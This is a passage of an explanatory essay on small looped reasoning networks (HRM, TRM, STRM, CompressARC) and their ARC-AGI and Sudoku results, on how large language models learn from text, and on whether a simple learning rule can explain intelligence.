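Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both modules with a single network of only two layers. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps track of three things: the question x, a draft answer y, and a hidden state z that serves as a scratchpad. If f is the network, it works like this:

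1. Turn the puzzle into numbers, x, and start with a standard y and z.
2. Update the hidden state six times: new z = f(x, y, z).
3. Update the draft once: new y = f(y, z).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run three times. This completes one round.
5. Start another round from the current y and z. After 16 rounds, read the answer from y.

The network does one job when its input includes x, as in step 2, and the other when x is missing, as in step 3. Each round runs the network 3 × 7 = 21 times, so 16 rounds run it 336 times and pass the numbers through 672 layers. A network with 672 separate layers of the same size would need 336 times as many parameters. For the version that does best on Sudoku, that would be about 1.7 billion parameters instead of 5 million.

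Training compares the draft with the right answer after every round and adjusts the weights each time. The network therefore learns to improve whatever draft it receives, including one that contains its own mistakes. It also learns to estimate whether the draft is already correct, so training can move on to another puzzle early.

Looping might help with a puzzle like Sudoku, where filling in one cell can settle a second, which settles a third. A network that runs once has to complete the whole chain within its few layers, but one that loops can store a partial result in y and z and continue from there.

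### How well it works

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reported it.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no loop | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku) or 19 million | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

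TRM's best-known scores, 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, come from two versions of the network. The ARC-AGI-1 version uses attention, which lets each cell of the grid draw on other cells to a degree that depends on what they contain. The Sudoku version gives each pair of positions a fixed connection, which suits a small grid that never changes size, but it solved none of the mazes. Both versions used the same loop, but the best architecture depended on the kind of puzzle.

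Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one part of the Sudoku version at a time. Using separate networks for z and y reduced the score from 87.4% to 82.4%. A four-layer network with half as many updates of z per draft scored 79.5%, using about the same total computation. She suspects that larger networks memorise the 1,000 training puzzles instead of learning to solve Sudokus, but she has no theory of why looping helps so much. More looping during training did not always help. Making each round about 70% deeper reduced the score to 84.2%.

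TRM's score dropped most, to 56.5%, when it was trained with HRM's shortcut, which traces errors back through only the last update of each module. TRM's usual training method traces them through the last seven updates in each round. Wang and colleagues defended the shortcut partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store a full history of its activity and work backwards through it. The loop therefore worked much better with a learning method that is harder to imagine in a brain.

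### Which parts of HRM mattered

HRM attracted a lot of attention, partly because of its brain-inspired design. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, analysed the network in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, compared with the 41% claimed for the public ones. The two sets were not matched for difficulty, and ARC Prize considered the drop large but within normal variation. It thought a network merely fitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less.

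The two modules made little difference. ARC Prize replaced them with an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind large language models, keeping the size and the outer loop the same. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that difference.

The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing two rounds instead of one, so that the network could refine its first answer once, raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the one-round score. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training, which apparently improved the network's first answer. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

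ARC Prize then removed most of the training tasks. HRM had trained on the example pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 in the public test. When it trained on the example pairs of only those 400, it still scored 31%. The other 560 tasks therefore added only about 10 points, which suggests that little of what HRM learned from one task helped it with others.

### Why the networks cannot attempt an unseen task

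A person solves an ARC-AGI task by working out the rule from its examples and applying it to a new input. HRM answers from one input grid and an identifier, without seeing the examples. The identifier is a label for the task and any rotation or change of colours applied to it. Each identifier has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the network until the list makes the network apply the right rule to the examples. At test time, the network gets a new input with an identifier from training. An unseen task has no trained identifier, so the network cannot attempt it until it is trained again with that task's examples.

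This is fair because training never includes the answers to the test inputs, but it means that the network learns the rule during training. ARC Prize's run on 100 hidden tasks took over nine hours, most of which went to training rather than producing answers.

TRM uses identifiers in the same way. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested one publicly released copy. It scored 40% with the correct identifiers and zero with blank or random ones, although the grids and the network were unchanged. They suggest that each identifier may retrieve a small program for its task, which the network then runs, but they did not look inside the network to check.

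The identifiers also make TRM much larger than the 7 million parameters usually given as its size. Each altered copy of a task has its own identifier, which is a list of 512 numbers. With 1,000 copies of each of the 400 test tasks, the identifiers contain about 205 million numbers, nearly 30 times the usual figure.

Two more of Roye-Azar and colleagues' results complicate the idea that TRM solves these tasks by running its loop for longer. Its 40% score depends on showing the network 1,000 altered copies of each test input and taking a vote. Given only the original, it scored 29.25%. The loop also added little at test time, since the score was 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth, and two extra steps didn't change it. These results come from one copy of TRM on one set of tasks, but they agree with ARC Prize's finding that the loop's main benefit comes during training.

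### Learning a single puzzle from scratch

CompressARC, the program in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), does all its learning at test time. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the public test puzzles. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would do about as well if it also had to learn each task separately.

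CompressARC is a practical relative of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Its network turns a table of random numbers into the complete puzzle, including the missing answer. Training reduces roughly this total:

bits of information in the random numbers + bits needed to correct the known grids

The missing answer does not count towards the second term, so that term does not restrict how the network fills it in. Liao and Gu rely on Occam's razor, assuming that a compact method for producing the known grids will probably produce the right answer too.

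In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. By training step 50, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes. By step 350 it had put the correct colours in the boxes on each side, and by step 1,500 it had the whole answer. The information that remained in its random numbers mainly recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is much how a person would describe the rule.

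However, the program is not literally a short description of the puzzle. The total number of bits counted in training leaves out those needed to write down the network's weights, which also change for every puzzle. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, compared with about 24,000 for a plain list of the colours in eight grids of the largest size.

Much of the knowledge is in the architecture. Liao and Gu built in the assumptions that swapping colours, rotating a grid or reordering the examples should not matter, and added operations for shifting patterns and extending them in a line. They call the design heavily engineered. A standard image network, trained on each puzzle in the same way, solved only 0.75% of the puzzles. So a general preference for short descriptions could achieve a lot with very little data, but only after people had designed an architecture in which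 the answers had short descriptions.

### One hidden state and one rule

HRM's two modules may have been unnecessary, but TRM did better with two memories than with one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared HRM on Sudoku with looped transformers of about the same size that had only one memory. The later *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) summarises the result as roughly a tie. But when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged y and z in TRM, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. She thought the network then had to use the same space for its answer and its working. Splitting z into several parts instead reduced the score from 87.4% to 77.6%.

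Glass and colleagues blame memorisation. When they trained a plain loop with one memory, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. They fixed this by making different parts of the memory change at different speeds. Their model, STRM, has a single state s and repeats a single update:

new s = (1 − a) × s + a × f(s, x)

The state contains 512 numbers for each cell, each with its own rate a between 1 and 1/49. If the network's output changes from 0 to 1, a number with a rate of 1 copies the change at once. A number with a rate of 1/49 rises to only 0.02 after one update, and to about 0.64 if the output stays at 1 for 49 updates. STRM takes its answer from only the slower half of the numbers, so a change in the output barely affects the answer unless it persists. During training, Glass and colleagues also vary the rates at random so the network cannot depend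 on their exact values.

STRM finished training at 91.2% on Sudoku-Extreme. TRM, with the same data and computation, peaked at 88.3%, then fell to 77.3%. STRM also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. With one shared rate instead of a range, its Sudoku score was 81.9%.

The new model has fewer parts but keeps the distinction between working and answer. As Glass and colleagues point out, the fast numbers behave like TRM's hidden state and the slow ones like its draft. This is close to HRM's brain-inspired idea that fast and slow processes should work together, although HRM's separate modules were a poor way to show that the idea matters.

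Other successors have nearly solved Sudoku-Extreme. Glass and colleagues cite one that reached 98.75% by choosing among many noisy attempts, and another that reached 99.90% with a method adapted from image generators. Progress on ARC-AGI has been slower. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Universal Reasoning Model* that a four-layer looped transformer scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, helped by an operation that mixes information between neighbouring cells.

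### Small loops and large models

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reported that TRM did better on ARC-AGI than most large language models, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but not Grok 4, another large model in her table, which scored 66.7% and 16.0%. By the end of that year, according to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers had reached 54%. In 2026 large models passed 90%. TRM's results therefore no longer show that a small looped network can outperform large models on these puzzles, but they still show how much one can do with few parameters.

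A score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is also less remarkable than it sounds. Liao and Gu cite a 2024 program that scored 40% on the private test by trying combinations of rules, without a neural network.

The comparison is unfair to both kinds of model. A large model gets the examples as part of the question and can answer without changing its weights, which HRM and TRM cannot do. But it has learned from enormous amounts of text, which may include ARC-AGI puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, it correctly matched numbers to ARC-AGI's colours, although nobody had told it the code. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the test.

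Large models use loops too. Each token (a word or piece of a word) they write becomes part of the input for the next, so their own text acts as memory. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, and a version designed to think for longer wrote 138,000. The success of large models is therefore not evidence against loops, although these models combine them with far more stored knowledge.

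### Computation without knowledge

The best evidence that looping itself helps comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared a transformer that ran four layers eight times with one that had 32 separate layers. Both did the same amount of computation, but the looped network had an eighth as many parameters. The looped network scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 23.75% for the other. Repeating the same layers may help because the network has to learn one step that is useful at every stage, which leaves less room for memorising.

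Running the loop for longer after training also improves results on Sudoku. With no change to its weights, STRM solved 85.1% of the test puzzles in 8 rounds, 91.2% in 16 and 96.7% in 64, as hypothesis A predicts. These are far more rounds than the three or so steps a monkey's visual system takes to recognise a difficult image, although a person working on a Sudoku has minutes rather than milliseconds.

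The skill that results can be very narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on ordinary Sudokus solved 63.5% of new ones but no 4 × 4 puzzles, which most people would find much easier. It could not process 16 × 16 grids. The paper proposes a network of 2 million parameters that treats the symbols as interchangeable, which is another assumption that people supplied and the loop did not learn. Training on more kinds of puzzle broadens the skill somewhat. A single STRM learned six types of pencil puzzle and solved 84.2% of the test examples, but all used 10 × 10 grids and the network had practised every type.

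With more rounds, a network can work out the consequences of information it already has, such as the clues in a Sudoku and the rules it learned in training, but it cannot gain facts that don't follow from that information. A network trained only on mazes will not discover what balloons are made of, however long it runs, and much of what people know consists of separate facts like this. Looping can greatly reduce the number of parameters a network needs for reasoning, but a system with broad knowledge still has to learn that knowledge and store it somewhere.

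## What large networks trained by simple rules show

A large language model starts as a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design but each have their own random weights. It gets its knowledge from text, and most of what it can do later comes from training on a single task, predicting the next token.

### How a language model learns

At each point in the training text, the network gives every possible next token a score. The probability of each token is proportional to e^score, and the error depends only on the probability P of the token that really came next:

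error = −log P

Suppose the text so far is "roses are red, violets are" and only three continuations are possible. The network gives "purple" a probability of 50%, and "blue" and "green" 25% each. The slope of the error with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one. If the next token is "blue" and the learning rate is 1, gradient descent raises the score of "blue" by 0.75, lowers "purple" by 0.5 and lowers "green" by 0.25. The probability of "blue" rises to about 52%. In a real network, training can change the scores only by changing the weights, so backpropagation calculates how each of the billions of weights should change.

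At this stage the model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reinforce its own successful answers. In a simple version, the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those in the wrong answers less likely, with a strength of 0.25. This signal is the difference between the actual and the expected reward, as dopamine is on the standard account. But backpropagation gives each weight its own correction, which a broadcast of dopamine cannot do.

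### Code, weights and text

The code for this can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains a small language model and generates text with it in 200 lines of plain Python, without any software libraries. At the top of the file, Karpathy calls it the complete algorithm and everything else "just efficiency". A usable chatbot takes more code. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, which covers everything from training to a web page for conversations in about 8,000 lines, although it relies on a large library. Running it for four hours on rented hardware costs about $100 and produces a model that can just about hold a conversation.

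The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, is one of the few developers of larger models that publish both the weights and the training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose largest member has 32 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Its main training covered 5.5 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages added about 0.2 trillion. Ai2 (2025) released the main dataset in full. The web pages that the team collected contain about 4.5 bytes per token, which gives a rough size for the text. The table assumes 40 characters per line of code.

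| | Amount | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt's code | 200 lines | 8 kilobytes |
| nanochat's code, without libraries | 8,000 lines | 320 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3's weights | 32 billion | 64 gigabytes |
| Olmo 3's training text | 5.7 trillion tokens | 25 terabytes |

The weights are 8 million times the size of the shortest code. The text is about 400 times the size of the weights, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit of storage per token, so the network cannot have stored most of the text word for word. It has to store patterns that help with many sentences, along with some of the facts.

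A short program could regenerate AlphaGo Zero from the rules of Go, but a program that regenerated Olmo 3's weights by repeating its training would also need the 25 terabytes of text. That is far more than the 64 gigabytes needed to list the weights. A much shorter description of the weights may exist, but the simple training code alone isn't one.

### Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen doubted that a program of up to a thousand lines could implement artificial intelligence. That doubt looks much weaker if the program is allowed to learn from text. It is still justified if the program must also contain the knowledge, because Olmo 3's weights take up 1.6 million times as much space as a thousand lines of code.

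Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think, the version trained to reason step by step, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and 83.3% on a set of programming problems. These results are well short of human intelligence in general, and it answered only 30.9% of questions in a test of often obscure facts. But Olmo 3 is a fairly small model, and much larger ones that also learn by predicting tokens and reinforcing successful answers have passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

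microgpt could not have produced Olmo 3 as written, because its network is closer to that of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it lacks the later training on good answers and reinforcement learning. A programmer could probably add simple versions of the missing parts and keep the program under a thousand lines. Python is a large program, but it contains nothing specific to human language, and the calculation needs only basic arithmetic and a few standard functions.

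A plain Python version would be far too slow. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 10^24 operations in total for Olmo 3. Plain Python might manage 10 million a second, so the run would take about 3.5 billion years. Ai2 trained the model in 47 days, using up to 1,024 specialised processors at a time. Universal search is also short but hopelessly slow, though engineers know how to make network training fast. The extra code for speed hardly changes what the network learns, so it seems fair to leave it out when judging how complex the learning rule is.

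In the same discussion, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in the 1980s that some of the advances AI needed might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen agreed that AI would need many simple, powerful ideas. Karpathy lists only seven items in his file, including the dataset. That is closer to a simple explanation than Nielsen expected, although each item took researchers years to develop.

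### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, predicted this kind of success in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computation eventually work better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. A similar pattern later followed in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computers get faster.

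Sutton called the contents of minds irredeemably complex, and concluded that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. Minsky had a similar view of a finished mind but gave the opposite advice about how to make one. A trained language model could contain thousands of specialised mechanisms, as hypothesis D proposes for the brain, even though one learning rule produced them all.

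The history is good evidence about what works when computation keeps getting cheaper, but weaker evidence about evolution, because brains had to run on the energy from food and learn within a lifetime. Built-in knowledge might be worth having under those limits.

### Why large networks do not just memorise

A network with billions of parameters could fit its training data in a vast number of ways, most of them useless on new data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied why training finds one of the useful ones, using a problem small enough to analyse fully. Each input is a string of seven 0s and 1s, so there are 128 possible inputs, and a function gives each one an answer of 0 or 1. The network is trained on the right answers for 64 inputs and then tested on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions match all 64 training answers, and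 picking one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other inputs.

Even before training, a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. The probability that it computes a given function has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the function's complexity grows. Johnston and colleagues proposed the same kind of limit for the forms that random mutations produce.

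The strength of this bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability P(f) of each function is proportional to 2^−K, the 20-bit functions have a total weight of 2^20 × 2^−20 = 1, and so do the 60-bit functions, so the network is equally likely to compute a function of either complexity. If the bias were half as strong, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−K/2), the totals would be 2^10 and 2^30, and the network would be about a million times more likely to compute a 60-bit function than a 20-bit one.

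Mingard and colleagues tested this by giving the same network a wider range of starting weights, which weakened the bias. Although the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, the network made many more mistakes on simple target functions, because training usually found a function that was too complex. When the target was very complex, both versions did badly. The probability of each function before training also helped to predict accurately which functions the trained networks would compute, so much of the bias seems to come from the architecture and the starting weights rather than from gradient descent.

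This fits Goldblum and colleagues' argument that one learner can serve many fields because real data tend to be simple. It also adds an experiment in which the researchers changed the bias. But seven-digit strings are very different from language. Mingard and colleagues also distinguish why large networks generalise at all from what makes one network better than another. Simplicity bias helps answer the first question, but it does not explain why it took decades of engineering to get from early networks to transformers.

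A preference for simple answers can also mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to problems that took evolution millions of years, because they often depend on superficial features of the training data. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and fail to recognise one on a beach. The objection concerns the function a network learns, so it doesn't count against a simple learning rule, but it does make a high score on familiar kinds of data weak evidence that the network has learned what a person would.

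### What people supplied

The strongest reason to doubt that a simple rule explains the model's abilities is that people wrote most of what the model learned from. Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's main dataset, academic documents 14% and computer code 7%. These texts contain explanations, proofs and arguments that took many people centuries to work out, whereas the early humans who invented arithmetic had no such texts to learn from.

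People also chose the text carefully. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, damaged text, other languages and duplicates. They sorted these into 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would work best. The final mixture repeats text from one collection of mathematical web pages, so that it contains more than four times the collection's original amount of text.

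A comparison with the previous model, Olmo 2, suggests that similar networks can differ greatly in maths and programming ability, depending on their data and training. Olmo 3 has much the same architecture, apart from changes that let it handle longer texts. Its base version, which comes before the separate stages of training on good answers and reinforcement, averaged 39.7 on programming tests, compared with 20.5 for the Olmo 2 model of the same size. A later part of the base version's training text already included many maths and programming problems. On the 2025 AIME, the finished Olmo 2 scored 0.9% and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1%. Olmo 3.1 Think had also learned from long examples of reasoning and from reinforcement, and it writes out its working before it answers.

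This counts against the idea that 200 lines of code explain what the model can do. But it isn't evidence of hundreds of separate learning mechanisms, since better textbooks would also improve a person's mathematics without changing how the brain learns. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether language models are a good example of his lesson, because they depend so heavily on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

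### Learning from as few words as a child

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Olmo 3's training text contains roughly 4 trillion, about 40,000 times as many. The genome cannot store the missing text, because its functional part holds only about 75 megabytes. If children manage with less, they must have better assumptions, a better learning rule or useful information from outside language.

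The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from a childlike amount of text. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round, reported that the winning design outperformed networks trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and understanding, for instance whether the network rated "the cats are asleep" as more probable than "the cats is asleep".

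So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar in such tests. But the winner went over its text hundreds of times, which no child does. It learned by filling in hidden words, and because different words were hidden each time, repetition helped it more than it would help a network that always predicts the next word. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to do better with the same limit on text. Computation can therefore make up for some of the missing data, but nobody has shown that a network trained on 100 million words can reason or converse like a 13-year-old.

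Another explanation for the gap is that children also see and touch the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, four times the size of Olmo 3's training text. This extra data might explain much of what children know about objects. It is a less convincing explanation for language, because children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently from a similar number of words. Some of the difference is therefore probably in how people learn, whether in the learning rule, the architecture or what they pay attention to.

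### A learning rule found by a machine

Researchers can apply the bitter lesson to the learning rule itself and let a machine look for a better one. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for reinforcement learning in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Their procedure has two levels of learning:

1. Many agents play different games, and all of them learn by the same rule.
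2. The rule is a neural network. It reads an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict.
3. Each agent adjusts its own weights to get closer to those targets.
4. The outer level measures how much reward the agents then earn, and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights of the rule.

After training on 57 Atari games, the rule outperformed every existing human-designed rule on those games. It also did better than existing methods on a separate set of games not used to discover it. The researchers left the meaning of some of the agents' predictions unspecified. Some of these predictions came to signal important upcoming events, such as large rewards, in ways that the usual estimate of value did not.

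The result is good evidence that human-designed rules are not the best possible. It also complicates the idea of a simple rule, because this one consists of trained weights and nobody can write it as a one-line formula like the one for temporal-difference learning. It may still be fairly simple by Kolmogorov's measure, because the outer procedure, the games and a short random seed could regenerate it. Each Atari game fits in about 16 kilobytes or less, so all 57 take up less than a megabyte.

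Evolution may have done something similar. If selection adjusted the brain's learning rule over millions of generations, the rule could work very well and still depend on hundreds of chemical details that no simple formula describes. Neuroscientists who expect a rule as simple as Hebb's might then find only approximations to the real one.

### What may still be missing

A machine can show that a simple rule is enough to produce an ability, but not that brains use the same rule. Real neurons probably don't use ordinary backpropagation, and language models learn from far more text than people do. Researchers disagree about whether brains and machines share a principle despite these differences, or whether an important principle is still undiscovered.

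Byrnes takes the second view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks the learning algorithm of the cortex is the main source of human intelligence and that language models lack it. People used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, although none of these resembles a task their ancestors faced on the savannah and nobody gave them expert solutions to copy. Byrnes therefore expects a future kind of AI to work from a fairly simple core that lets it figure things out for itself, as people do.

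Critics replied that language models may already share the cortex's main principle, since both seem to build a general model of the world by learning to predict. On this view, the most important differences come from the brain regions below the cortex, which help select actions and provide rewards and have no counterpart in language models. The next advance might therefore add such parts to a language model instead of replacing it. One critic also suspected that people overlook the simple core because they expect something more elegant than attention, backpropagation and a lot of data.

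The critics' best evidence is that several different architectures now perform about as well as transformers. If design details made little difference, most of the progress would come from scale, and there would be less reason to expect a breakthrough from a new design. But comparing these networks cannot reveal a principle they all lack, and another participant in the discussion pointed out that they might share a limitation because they learn from similar text in a similar way.

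Prediction is also a very broad similarity. Weather models predict too, and even if the cortex and a transformer both reduce prediction error, they could differ in how quickly they learn or in what they can do with what they learn. The gap in data is the clearest sign of such a difference, at least for language. It somewhat supports Byrnes's view, although better training methods or suitable rewards might close the gap without a new core algorithm.

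The answer affects how suddenly AI might advance. If a simple and much more efficient algorithm exists, a small team might find it and quickly go from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability. Byrnes's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to this possibility. Brains use so little power that such a system might not need a huge data centre, and a short algorithm would be easy to copy. Governments that monitor only the largest training runs could miss it.

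If language models already have the main principle, progress should depend more on data, computing power and many separate improvements. Large projects would have an advantage, and outsiders would usually see weaker versions before stronger ones. Progress could still be fast, because AI systems could speed up the research. Finding a new, simple principle wouldn't guarantee a sudden jump either. People have an efficient learning algorithm and still need about 20 years to become experts, so for a sudden jump, a system built on the new principle would also have to learn faster than a person or share what it learned among many copies.

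Researchers could help decide between these views by giving a new learning algorithm no more words than a child hears, with ordinary sights and sounds if it needs them, and testing whether it can work out ideas that nobody has taught it. If a small program succeeded where current networks failed even with the same experience and plenty of computing power, Byrnes would have strong evidence for a missing core. If current networks caught up after a series of modest changes to their training, the critics would have the better case.
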